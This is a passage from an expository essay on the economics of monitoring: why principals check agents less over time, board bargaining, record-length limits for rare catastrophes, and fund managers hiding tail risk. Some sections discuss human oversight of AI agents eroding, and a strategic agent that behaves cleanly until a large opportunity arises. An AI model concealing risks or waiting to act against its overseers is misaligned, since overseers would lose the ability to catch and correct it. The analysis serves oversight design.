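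A more far-sighted employer also considers what she might learn from a review. If it exposes him, she can review him every month from then on, which saves her $1,500 a month on average after costs. If she values a dollar next month at 99 cents today, she continues until she has 26 clean reviews and the chance that he is bad is 1 in 280. Then she too stops for good. It is rational for her to accept that she may be wrong and never find out, because one more review would cost more than the small chance of catching him is worth.

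This reasoning depends on the bookkeeper's type being fixed. If an honest bookkeeper has a 1% chance of turning bad each month, the chance that he is bad passes 1 in 16 after seven months without a review. A review then pays for itself within the month, so an employer who still doesn't do one is making a mistake.

The problem is worse when the principal's job changes hands. A manager who is about to leave gains nothing from what her successors would learn from a review, so she stops after ten clean reviews. If every manager stays only briefly, each acts rationally in stopping there, but nobody does the other sixteen reviews, which would be worth their cost to the firm.

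Liu's *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (2011) studies a market in which customers must pay to see how a firm has behaved. Each customer deals with the firm once. An opportunistic firm behaves well until its past misconduct is too old for any customer to find. It then exploits the customers who trust it most and starts rebuilding its reputation.

The cycle appears in a simplified version where each customer sees only the firm's last transaction and at least half of all firms are good. A firm earns 3 by cheating a trusting customer and 2 by serving him honestly. With a wary customer, it earns 1 by cheating and 0 by being honest. Customers trust a firm if it is at least as likely to be honest as to cheat. In equilibrium, an opportunistic firm always cheats a customer who sees that its last transaction was honest. If its last transaction was dishonest, it is honest half the time.

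In Liu's market, costly evidence leads to cycles rather than a lasting decline in monitoring, because each new customer decides afresh whether to look. Liu (2006), in an earlier version of *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics*, finds that customers always randomise how much information they buy. But an employer who already trusts her bookkeeper has less reason to buy any.

Customers may also trust a firm that they know to be opportunistic. In the model in *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014), new customers see only the last few periods of a firm's record. Some can tell that the firm is opportunistic, but they trust it anyway while its reputation is still growing. They profit from this "reputation bubble" at the expense of later customers who know less. A manager could likewise know that a contractor is unreliable and still leave him unaudited because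 she expects to have moved on before he causes trouble.

### A successful agent bargains for less monitoring

Even a principal who still gets evidence may lose the power to act on it. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, ask how a chief executive's influence over the choice of directors affects their monitoring of him. His bargaining power comes from his perceived ability compared with that of possible successors. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, restate the model in these steps:

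1. The board sees the chief executive's first results, updates its estimate of his ability, and may replace him.
2. If he stays, he and the board bargain over his pay and over who fills the vacant seats.
3. The new board decides how hard to investigate him. Investigating is a burden to directors, and a greater one to those who are less independent.
4. If the investigation suggests that he is worse than a typical replacement, the board dismisses him.

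An investigation is worth making only if it might lead to a dismissal. Suppose chief executives differ in what they add to yearly earnings, with a standard deviation of $10 million, and that a year's results and an investigation each measure this with an error whose standard deviation is also $10 million. Investigating an unknown newcomer is worth $2.8 million. If his first results raise the board's estimate of him to $2.5 million above the average candidate, investigating him then is worth only $0.67 million, because the board thinks better of him and is surer of its opinion.

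Suppose that investigating with probability P costs the original directors $4 million × P²/2. They would then investigate the newcomer with probability 71% and the proven man with probability 17%. So far, monitoring has fallen only because the board has learned something.

Bargaining lowers the probability of investigation further. Suppose the CEO values his job at $1 million beyond his salary, and an investigation would end in his dismissal 27% of the time. The directors alone would choose a board that investigates with probability 17%, but they and the CEO do best jointly with a less independent board that investigates with probability 10%. The change is worth about $18,000 to him and costs the directors only $9,000, because a small move away from their own best choice hardly hurts them. To give him the same benefit in salary, they would have to pay the full $18,000. *The Role of Boards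 of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) explains that boards therefore give way more readily on independence than on pay.

The bargain is rational for everyone who negotiates it, but shareholders have no part in the negotiation and don't benefit from the directors' lighter workload. In the example, shareholders lose about $46,000 in the value of monitoring and save about $14,000 in pay.

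Monitoring recovers only in part because the new directors keep their seats when the news turns bad. They investigate more when their opinion of the chief executive falls, but always with only 60% of the probability that the old board would have chosen. If they dismiss him, they investigate his unknown successor with probability 42% instead of the old board's 71%. A bookkeeper who is the only person who understands the ledger has similar bargaining power, since an employer who fears losing him may hesitate to insist on a review.

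### The ability to check decays

In the models so far, a check costs the same however long the principal has gone without making one. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, drop this assumption in a model of firms that delegate work to AI agents. People learn to judge work by doing it. When agents take over the work, people stop gaining experience while what they already have fades. The cost of checking a task is

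wage × time needed to see whether the work was right / experience.

Experience grows with time spent on the work or on simulated practice, and a fixed fraction of it fades each year. Suppose the bookkeeper's employer once spent half her working time on accounts, now spends a tenth, and loses a fifth of her experience each year. The last column of the table shows how likely harm must be before a review is worth doing.

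| Years since she delegated the work | Experience left | Cost of a review | Chance of harm that justifies a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $100 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 49% | $202 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 31% | $324 | 4.1% |
| Long run | 20% | $500 | 6.3% |

If bad news raises the chance of harm to 3%, it is rational for her to resume reviewing his work in year 5 but not in year 10. She might have kept reviewing worthwhile in year 10 by practising, but she would have to spend another 15% of her working time on practice to keep a review from ever costing more than $200.

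Dismantling an audit team has a similar effect. Suppose the employer has let a part-time auditor go and would have to spend $3,000 to replace him. If the chance of harm rises to 2%, monthly reviews would save her $60 a month after costs, so she would need more than four years to recover the $3,000. She can reasonably decide not to replace him. Letting him go was a mistake if she ignored the cost of reversing that decision.

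Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will often choose not to check agents even when they foresee the consequences, because a firm that deploys unchecked agents keeps the savings while others bear part of the risk. Firms also have a reason not to keep beginners on routine work, because a firm that does so pays for their experience and competitors may later hire them away. Cutting checks and cutting training can both be rational for each firm and still harm the economy.

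Firms could use AI systems to check other AI systems, which would make human experience less important. Catalini and colleagues warn that systems built alike tend to miss the same errors, so these checks may produce false confidence. Their model assumes a large penalty for shared errors, and the case for preserving human skill is weaker if that penalty is small.

Continuing to check may not preserve the skill either. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an AI agent wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Users read and approve plans instead of doing the work, and after many requests they approve with less and less thought. Actual monitoring therefore falls even though the official level has not changed. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare cases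 in which they have to take over.

Training can reinforce the decline in monitoring. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success, mistakenly assuming that someone has examined the work. A tired user's approvals then reward the agent for confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next problem harder to notice. The user may also be making a mistake by approving work quickly, because this saves effort now and the loss of skill appears only later.

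The evidence for this argument is still early, and much of it is self-reported by users. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that agents demand more attention, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while it is working.

### Each cut looks small next to the last one

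Monitoring can also disappear through a series of small cuts that nobody would have accepted all at once. In an earlier example, an employer chose how many hours to review each month, at $100 an hour. With a 5% chance of harm, her best choice was 1.6 hours. Suppose she now cuts the review by six minutes at a time. After counting the time saved, the first cut leaves her 62 cents a month worse off, and the last, from six minutes to none, leaves her another $38 a month worse off. If she judges each cut separately and ignores any loss under $40 a month, she can make all sixteen cuts and end up with no review, $239 a month worse off than when she started.

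An employer who accepts a series of small cuts to monitoring makes a mistake when her aims have not changed and she would have rejected the total cut at the start. She could avoid this by comparing each new schedule with the original one. Small steps do no harm in themselves, since an employer who weighed every cut exactly would refuse the first.

When a board's membership changes, the standard by which it judges its monitoring can change too. Hermalin and Weisbach note that an incumbent board regards its own vigilance as optimal, so it always expects to lose little from a further small reduction. Their model has only one round of bargaining. If the chief executive in the example bargained again with each new board, and the board's opinion of him stayed the same, the probability of an investigation would fall from 17% to 10%, 6%, 4% and 2%. The four boards, each using its own standard, would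 put their combined loss at about $20,000, but by the original board's standard the loss is $43,000. The original board would have refused this result, even though each board chose rationally.

### Five tests of whether the decline is rational

An observer can rarely see a principal's beliefs, but can often see how her monitoring responds to events. The five questions below help distinguish rational updating from inattention. They cover only changes in monitoring, so a principal could pass all five and still monitor too much or too little overall.

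1. **Does monitoring fall with informative outcomes, and not with mere time?** Clean months are weak evidence, as earlier examples showed, if nobody reviewed them or the agent had no reason to misbehave. Informative outcomes needn't be good ones. In the chief executive example, results that leave the board's estimate exactly where it was still cut the value of another investigation from $2.8 million to $1.6 million, because the board is surer of the estimate. Reviewers may also get faster with practice, so shorter reviews are not always weaker ones. It is more worrying if reviews get shorter as the work becomes more complex, a warning sign that Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking.

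2. **Does monitoring stay higher where the stakes are higher?** With a 2% chance of harm, the employer's best review takes 0.7 hours when $10,000 is at risk and 2.1 hours when $40,000 is. If she gives both the same time, she is responding to the bookkeeper's name and not to the expected loss. Mitchell and colleagues propose a related sign for AI agents, which is whether the user asks for more information when the stakes rise.

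3. **Does monitoring recover after a failure?** The recovery should match what the failure reveals. Suppose good bookkeepers also cause harm by accident, in 2% of months, and the chance that this one is bad is 5%. One harmful month raises that chance to 34% and nearly triples the risk of harm in the next month, from 2.9% to 8.2%. A sharp reaction is not proof of good judgement, because, as Hermalin and Weisbach point out, people tend to give new signals too much weight and earlier evidence too little. Nor does a missing reaction prove inattention. An employer whose reviews now cost three times as much may have good reason not to resume them.

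4. **Does monitoring recover when the agent is replaced or changed?** A new chief executive is worth watching more closely than an established one, whatever his predecessor's record. Even the possibility of a change, such as an update to an AI agent, can be enough. Take the employer who stopped reviewing after eight clean months. If there is just a 10% chance that an update has made the agent as uncertain as a newcomer, the expected saving from a review rises from $85 to about $116, and reviewing is worth its $100 cost again.

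5. **Do some random checks remain?** An employer who is sure that the agent's type never changes can rationally stop altogether, as the one with 26 clean reviews did. If the type may change, or the agent may be strategic, she needs some checks. Where harm shows up only in reviews, reviewing one month in ten would take about five years on average to expose a bad bookkeeper, so such checks provide evidence slowly. They work better as a deterrent. They give him an 8% chance of being caught each time he steals, which is enough if losing the job would cost him more than 12.5 times what he takes. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, which tests whether the person doing the checking is still paying attention.

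## What a clean record shows about rare catastrophes

When an employer stops reviewing her bookkeeper's work, she is relying on his record to show that harm has become too unlikely to justify checking. A few clean years can show that if he could cost her $10,000, but if he could cost her $100 million, even a lifetime of clean work would be too short a record unless she had other evidence about him.

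### How long the record has to be

As in the first example, a check pays for itself when c < d × p × L, with a cost of c = 1 (in units of $100) and a detection probability of d = 0.8. In that example the employer knew that a bad bookkeeper did harm in a fifth of all months. Suppose now that she doesn't know p and starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n trials (each one month's work or one task) without harm, her average estimate of p is 1/(n + 2). She stops checking when 0.8 × L / (n + 2) falls to 1, which takes 0.8 × L − 2 clean trials.

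The true p could well be higher than this average. A stricter employer instead uses the highest p that would still give the agent a 5% chance of a clean record. An agent gets through n trials without harm with probability (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. By this "rule of three", p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence after n clean trials. If the employer uses this bound instead of the average, she needs 2.4 × L clean trials.

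| Possible loss | L | Clean trials needed, bad type known | Uniform prior | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100 | 8 | 78 | 240 |
| $100,000 | 1,000 | 18 | 798 | 2,400 |
| $100 million | 1,000,000 | 49 | about 800,000 | 2.4 million |

At one trial a month, 800,000 trials take about 67,000 years. An AI agent that completes 1,000 tasks a day reaches that number in a little over two years, but its tasks count as trials only if the catastrophe could have happened on each of them.

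The results in the third column depend heavily on what the employer believed beforehand. Four years of clean months seem to justify trusting a bookkeeper with $100 million, but only because the employer assumed that every bad bookkeeper reveals himself about once in five months. She ruled out a bookkeeper who does harm once in 10,000 months before she looked at any evidence.

Strigini (2021) cites a real application of the rule of three to driverless cars, by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more than about one fatality per 100 million miles, testers would have to drive it 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

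### When authority grows with the record

These counts hold L fixed, but a trusted agent usually gets more authority. Suppose the employer lets the bookkeeper control another $1,000 for every clean month, so that L = 10n. The expected saving from a check is then 8n / (n + 2). It rises from 6.7 after ten months to 7.9 after ten years, and never falls back towards the check's cost of 1. The expected loss doesn't shrink as her estimate of p falls, because L rises as fast. With this prior, checks eventually become worth their cost and stay so whenever each clean month adds more than $125 to the possible loss.

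If his authority grew more slowly, she could check him less over time. For example, if she doubled it each time his record became four times as long, the expected loss would halve at each step. The expected loss would also fall in the first example, where six more clean months were enough to offset a fourfold rise in L.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose extending the use of a new system only as safe operation accumulates. Under the uniform prior, after 100 clean trials, the risk of a failure in the next 11 is about 10%. The chance of getting from 100 clean trials to 100,000 without a failure is only about one in a thousand, however small the steps. Small steps limit how much is at stake when a failure occurs, but the principal needs a reason from outside the record to believe that no failure will occur.

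### A suspicion that the record cannot reduce

So far, we have assumed that the agent causes harm at random. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that he is strategic and waiting for a particular opportunity, such as control of a $100 million payment, much as Sobel's adviser waited for larger stakes. A strategic agent would behave exactly like an honest one until that opportunity came, so clean trials give the employer no evidence either way, and her suspicion stays at 10% however many she counts.

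When the payment arrives, a check saves an average of 0.8 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 80,000 times its cost, or $8 million. An employer who had counted 800,000 clean trials and applied the uniform prior would estimate the saving at about $100. Even if the probability she assigned to her suspicion were only one in 100,000, the check would be worth eight times its cost.

A spotless record can even increase suspicion. If honest agents slip up on average once in 1,000 trials and a waiting agent takes care never to slip up, then 1,000 clean trials raise the probability that an agent is waiting from 10% to 23%.

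The record would count for more if the agent had already passed up comparable opportunities when he thought nobody was looking. The principal also needs a reason for the 10% figure, because otherwise she could justify any amount of checking by imagining an agent who is waiting for such an opportunity. But if she has a reason to suspect one, more months of ordinary work give her no grounds to drop that suspicion.

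### The limit in reliability engineering

Engineers who certify software faced the same problem decades ago. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. This is less strict than it sounds, because a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

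An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure should give even odds that the next t hours will also be free of failures. To give even odds to a billion hours without a failure, she would first have to watch for a billion failure-free hours. Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the frequent ones show up early. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

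Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour mission is one in a billion, a tester with one copy of the system would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years. They allow an exception for systems that run slowly in use but quickly in testing. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the average wait would be 16 days.

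This exception has become more important as computing has become cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid, but noted that engineers could now simulate very long tests. The doubt is then whether the test setup is trustworthy and recognises every failure. They also complained that readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit, when how much anyone can show in advance depends on the system and the available evidence.

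### Evidence from outside the record

Aircraft do get certified, and their record is good. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation. Careful development gives the assessor some confidence f that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If it does have one, let q be the chance of failure on each flight. The probability of n flights without failure is then

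f + (1 − f) × (1 − q)^n.

The first term does not shrink as n grows. Suppose an aircraft type has completed 1,000 test flights without a failure. An assessor who starts from ignorance would put the chance that the next 10,000 flights are also clean at only 9%. If she was 90% confident beforehand that the software had no such faults, the chance is about 93%, even with the least favourable assumption about q. Rushby and colleagues add that certifiers need confidence only for the first few months and a small fleet. A clean record from those months then supports confidence in the next, larger stage.

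The same reasoning shortens the employer's wait. Suppose she is 90% sure that her agent cannot cause the $100 million loss at all, and knows nothing else about p. After n clean trials, the most worrying possibility is a flaw that causes the loss about once in n trials. A more common flaw would probably have appeared by now, and a rarer one would do less harm. In that worst case, her estimate of p is about 0.04/n, so she can stop checking after about 31,000 clean trials instead of 800,000. If she is 99% sure, she can stop after about 3,000.

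The 90% is hard to justify. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, a uniform prior still leaves a one-in-twelve chance that it fails next time. A mathematical proof of correctness applies to a description of the system, which may differ from the system in use. Building two versions separately helps less than it would if their failures were independent, because both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that combining such evidence raises confidence, but not dramatically, and in 2011 they regretted how little data anyone had collected on whether recommended practices work. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which careful advance assessments proved badly wrong.

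A small chance that such an assessment is wrong can account for most of the risk. In an example from Strigini (2025), an analysis puts the risk of a mishap at one in ten million per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the risk is really one in a hundred. Taking both possibilities into account, the risk is about one in a thousand. A short record is very useful here, because 1,000 clean missions would make the one-in-a-hundred possibility almost negligible. Such a record can help rule out frequent failures that the design evidence missed, but it can't replace that evidence for rare ones.

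Near misses also provide evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the employer knows that only one near miss in 1,000 turns into the catastrophe. If n trials pass without even a near miss, her estimate of p falls to 1/(1,000 × (n + 2)), so about 800 such trials lower it as much as 800,000 trials without a catastrophe. Strigini similarly says that safe operation is rightly reassuring if it is also free of surprises and strictly monitored. Monitoring is essential because a near miss causes no loss that someone could notice later. A principal who reduces monitoring therefore also loses the evidence that could most quickly justify reducing it. An agent who is waiting for the right moment to betray her, however, will not produce any near misses.

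### What happens when the assumptions fail

Besides fixed stakes, the argument for checking less rests on five assumptions that often fail for rare catastrophes.

How long checking must continue depends on the largest possible loss. Suppose the smallest harm costs $10,000, one in ten reaches $1 million, one in a hundred reaches $100 million, and so on. If no harm can exceed $100 million, the average is about $2 million, and checking stops after about 16,000 clean trials. If the limit is $10 billion, the average is about $20 million, and checking takes ten times as many trials. With no limit, the average is infinite and checking never stops under the rule. The case for relaxing checks still holds for work with small, capped losses. For other work, limiting what the agent can access may help more than years of further good behaviour.

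In most of the reputation models, one bad outcome exposes the agent, and the principal then dismisses him or resumes her checks. Neither response helps her if the failure has ruined her. The one-period rule still holds if L includes everything she would lose. If a $100,000 theft would sink a business worth $5 million, she needs about 40,000 clean trials instead of 798. The agent may still behave well to keep his job. But relaxing her checks now and tightening them after the first failure, which is sensible for small losses, would not protect her from a ruinous one.

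Ruin also distorts the evidence she can gather from others. If 1,000 firms each run a 1% yearly risk of a fatal failure, about 605 will still exist after 50 years, all with perfect records. An estimate based only on those firms would put the risk at zero.

A clean record can be weaker evidence of a low failure rate when trials are not independent. A thousand invoices in the same format may amount to little more than one trial. If tasks come in batches of 50 that succeed or fail together, 800,000 clean tasks count as only 16,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is unsure whether trials are independent and makes the most cautious assumptions consistent with her beliefs. As the clean record grows, her confidence that the failure rate is acceptably low first rises and can then fall, because a very long run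 of successes starts to suggest that the tests were too easy or that some failures went undetected.

If the system might be entirely free of faults, the principal's confidence levels off instead of falling. With a 70% prior belief in perfection and a 10% prior belief that failures cluster, it levels off at 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or about 88%. A few isolated failures can eventually leave her more confident than a clean record would, because they rule out the possibility that every trial was bound to turn out like the one before. In this model, a clean record still raises her confidence at first, but she can't assume that the next 100,000 trials will be as informative as the last 100,000.

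A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that has operated safely in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. Although the assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous than the old one, 1,000 clean trials in the old season count for only about as much as 120 in the new one. If the car also has 200 clean trials in the new season, the old 1,000 raise her confidence in it from 84% to 90%, and more driving in the old season would add little.

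Repeated changes keep p above a minimum, as they would for Diamond's lenders. Suppose each trial has a one-in-10,000 chance of a change that forces the employer, who has a uniform prior, to start learning again. Her estimate of p can then never fall much below one in 10,000. For any loss above $1.25 million, she should never stop checking. For smaller losses she can still stop, and she can use her record after each change to decide when.

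**The estimate assumes that failures come to light in time.** If only a tenth of harms ever surface, the employer needs about ten times as many clean trials, or eight million for the $100 million loss. If harm takes a year to surface, the latest year of the record gives her almost no evidence. Vague records are also a problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can brake when it should not or fail to brake when it should. If the log records only that the monitor failed and not in which way, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when she tries to use the data cautiously.

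If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. A principal who blocks a suspicious payment has the same problem. A longer record still helps if visibility is partial, though more slowly, but not if there is none.

### Two models of checking AI work

Two recent models apply this kind of reasoning to people who use AI. In *When Should Users Check?*, an agent carries out a task in many steps, and a mistake at one step makes every later step wrong too. At each checkpoint, the user checks the result so far. If it is wrong, she finds the first bad step, corrects it, and waits while the agent redoes the rest. The model places checkpoints to minimise the total time.

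A rough version of the model shows how checks become less frequent as errors become rarer. Suppose confirming takes 10 seconds, as does each step the user must inspect or the agent must redo. After an error, the number of steps she inspects plus the number the agent redoes is about the number of steps since the last check. If e is the chance of an error at each step and she checks every k steps, the average time per step is about 10/k seconds for confirming and 10 × e × k seconds for repairs. The total is smallest when k is 1/√e. At an error rate of 1% she should check every 10 steps, and at 0.01% every 100. The model can estimate the error rate from the agent's record, raising its estimate of the chance of success after each correct step.

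In a test with 48 people, checkpoints placed this way reduced the average time for a task from 265 to 229 seconds. Tasks took about 29% less time when the error came early, but slightly longer than with a single final check when it came late.

The model counts only the user's time and assumes that the user can always redo a bad step. Suppose instead that one step sends $1 million to an account that may be wrong. At an error rate of 0.01%, the expected loss is $100, so a ten-second check just before that step is clearly worthwhile, even though the schedule would allow 100 steps without one. The paper suggests that designers consider mandatory checks on high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Users may also miss errors when they look, as participants did in 5 of 40 trials in the paper's preliminary study. The spacing rule therefore still works for visible mistakes that the user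 can undo, but irreversible steps need a separate rule based on the size of the loss.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI system and how carefully to check the result. Her employer has more at stake. In one case from their default numbers, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 to her and 14 to her employer, while failure lowers her payoff by 6 and her employer's by 12. The effort of doing the task herself lowers her payoff by 2 and her employer's by 0.6.

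If a worker does the work herself, she gets 2.5 on average and her employer gets 6.9. If she delegates it to the AI without checking, she gets 3.1 and her employer gets 4.9. A worker who is poor at spotting the AI's errors will therefore delegate and not check. She understands the odds, so she isn't being complacent, but her choice leaves her employer worse off.

Better AI can make this worse. Suppose another worker, equally poor at spotting errors, needs effort worth only 1. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, she does the task herself and her employer gets 7.2. When the AI improves to 70%, she delegates and her employer gets 6.2. If the AI still succeeds only 65% of the time but she believes it has improved, perhaps because it has done well on easy tasks, she delegates and her employer gets 4.9.

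Huang and colleagues also fit their model to one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases. With AI help, the clinician took about a third less time but matched the experts on every condition in 40% of cases, compared with 45% without it. The researchers present this as an illustration of how to estimate the model, not as a test of it.

The model covers a single task with fixed losses, so it has no track record and no catastrophe. Adding a catastrophe widens the gap between the worker's interests and the employer's. Suppose one AI failure in 10,000 costs the employer an extra 1,000,000. In the first example, the employer's average payoff from unchecked delegation falls from 4.9 to −30. The worker's payoffs do not change, so she makes the same choice. Huang and colleagues find that paying workers for verification makes them check more, if the employer can observe the checking. This holds however large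 the loss is, but the right payment depends on the size of the loss.

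## Records that conceal tail risk, and losses the agent cannot pay for

A clean record is weak evidence about rare catastrophes when it contains too few trials. It can also be misleading, because some agents can get good ordinary results by accepting a tail risk, which is economists' term for a small probability of a loss far larger than any in the track record. Fund managers can take such risks easily. For example, a manager can sell insurance against a market crash and, until the crash comes, collect premiums that look like the result of skill.

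### Copying ten good years

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, show that managers with no skill can capture a sizable part of the fees meant for skilled ones. Their earlier paper, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), explains the method, which requires only fair bets.

Suppose a manager holds $100 million in government bonds and wants to beat them by 4% this year. He picks an event with a probability of 3.85%, such as an unusually large rise in share prices, and promises to pay $104 million if it happens. Buyers pay him a fair price of $4 million for this promise. He puts that into bonds too, so he has just enough to cover the payout. If the event doesn't happen, he has beaten the bonds by 4%. If it does, his investors lose everything except the year's interest.

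These bets add nothing on average, since 0.9615 × 104 = 100. But the manager gets through one year with probability 1/1.04, and through ten years in a row with probability 1/1.04^10, or about 68%. More generally, if he wants to multiply the bonds' return by x₁ in the first year, x₂ in the second and so on up to year T, he succeeds with probability

1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T).

| Excess return copied each year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
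|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 4% | 82% | 68% | 46% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

A skilled manager who really earns an extra 4% every year has the same record. After ten good years, an investor who initially thought the two equally likely would be only 60% sure that the manager was skilled. Noe and Young (2012) calculate in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector* that she would need about 38 years of data to be 95% sure, even if the excess return were 8% a year.

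Checking the results more often does not help her. If the manager has to report every day, he can make a much smaller bet each day and still have a 68% chance of lasting ten years. Foster and Young point out that an unskilled manager may take risks of this kind while sincerely believing in his own talent.

### Why different pay does not solve the problem

If a contract has no penalties, the unskilled manager in the 4% example can expect to earn at least 68% as much in fees as the skilled one. Several common reforms are meant to make him share the losses.

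One is to postpone his bonus. Noe and Young describe a trader who gets 20% of the amount by which he beats the market. He beats it by 5% a year, with a 5% chance each year of wiping out the fund. If the bank pays him every year, he earns 5% of the fund over five good years. If it pays him only at the end of the five years, he gets 5.6%, because his gains have compounded, and he has a 77% chance of collecting it. The delay costs him the bonuses he would have kept from the years before a crash, but on this simple arithmetic he expects about 4.3% of the fund either way. A clawback, which lets the bank reclaim past bonuses after a crash, works similarly.

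Making the manager invest his own money in the fund does not separate skilled managers from unskilled ones either. The unskilled manager still expects to end up with 68% as much wealth as the skilled one, and he may be able to offset his share of the risk with private trades.

Penalties fail because, among managers who care only about average gains, a deposit large enough to keep out the unskilled also keeps out the skilled. Suppose each manager must deposit $10 million for ten years and loses it if the fund crashes. The unskilled manager has a 32% chance of losing the deposit and a 68% chance of earning his fees, so he takes the job only if the fees exceed $4.8 million. The skilled manager will not lose his deposit, but he could have earned an extra 48%, or $4.8 million, by investing it himself, so he also takes the job only if the fees exceed that amount.

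Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers from returns alone. Postponed bonuses and clawbacks will not stop the gaming unless investors can also see managers' positions and strategies, so the principal has to monitor how the agent produces the results. A 2008 version of *The Hedge Fund Game* adds that skilled managers will need something other than their track records to distinguish themselves.

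In the fund example, an investor would learn more from one look at the manager's promises than from ten years of returns. Real positions are harder to read. Foster and Young warn in an earlier draft that more complicated schemes could escape detection even in a detailed audit, and that it is extremely difficult to design risk measures that managers cannot get around with derivatives.

Lagziel and Lehrer (2016), in *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet*, avoided the result on penalties by making managers compete for each other's deposits. Suppose a skilled manager earns 5% for certain and an unskilled one copies his returns for a single year. Each manages $100 million for a fee of 1% of the final value. If each had to put up a separate deposit of $50 million, neither would take part. But if the skilled manager receives the unskilled one's deposit when the latter's fund crashes,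 the skilled manager expects to gain about $0.9 million and the unskilled one expects to lose $1.4 million.

This solution needs large deposits, and Lagziel and Lehrer assume that no manager can more than double his money in one period. The simple version here also needs a skilled manager among the competitors. Without one, two unskilled managers with independent bets would both take part, because neither would expect to lose much to the other.

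### When a good record brings in more money

Investors usually give more money to managers who have done well, as an employer gives more authority to a bookkeeper she trusts. Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, study how this affects a manager who can secretly take gambles that earn nothing on average. In a simplified version of their model, he can choose any pattern of gains and losses, and his best choice is to sell insurance against disaster. He adds random noise to the premiums so that investors cannot work out what he is doing.

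A fund manager has more reason to gamble if a few good results would greatly improve investors' opinion of him, if he could use his skill on a much larger fund, and if he is impatient. Impatience matters because gambling improves his reputation only for a time. In the model, "fallen stars", managers who showed great promise and then had disappointing results, are especially likely to gamble.

Many hedge funds charge a performance fee only on gains above the fund's previous peak. Makarov and Plantin find that this fee does not encourage gambling if the amount of money in the fund doesn't depend on results. It no longer generally prevents gambling once good results attract new money and bad results drive money away. A fee that is safe while the agent's authority is fixed can therefore become unsafe if his authority grows with his record.

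They propose a contract that times the manager's pay according to his cumulative performance. It removes the motive to gamble because investors eventually learn his true skill. The contract must also keep the promised pay high enough that he does not leave. Judging by Foster and Young's numbers, learning his skill could take decades if the excess return is modest, so investors may need to be very patient.

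In *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps* (2015), star funds use their status to charge investors more and expose them to tail risk, while poor performers may fall into a trap in which they struggle to attract money. A principal looking for hidden gambles would therefore have reason to check both stars and fallen stars.

### The price of care that rarely matters

An agent may also create tail risk by neglecting a dull precaution. In another of Noe and Young's examples, a bank worth £1 billion has a 1% chance of facing a threat that would destroy it. A diligent risk manager would always spot the threat in time, but diligence costs him £10,000 in effort, and the bank cannot observe it. Because his liability is limited, the worst the bank can do to him after a collapse is pay him nothing.

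If the bank pays him p whenever it survives, he gets p − £10,000 by being diligent and 0.99p on average by neglecting his work. He is diligent only if p is at least £1 million, a hundred times the cost of his effort. A scientist with a 1% chance of making a discovery would also need a £1 million bonus to justify £10,000 of effort, but her employer would pay it only one time in a hundred. The bank pays almost every time, because it usually survives whether or not its risk manager does his job. (Noe and Young estimate that typical risk aversion would reduce the payment to about £330,000.)

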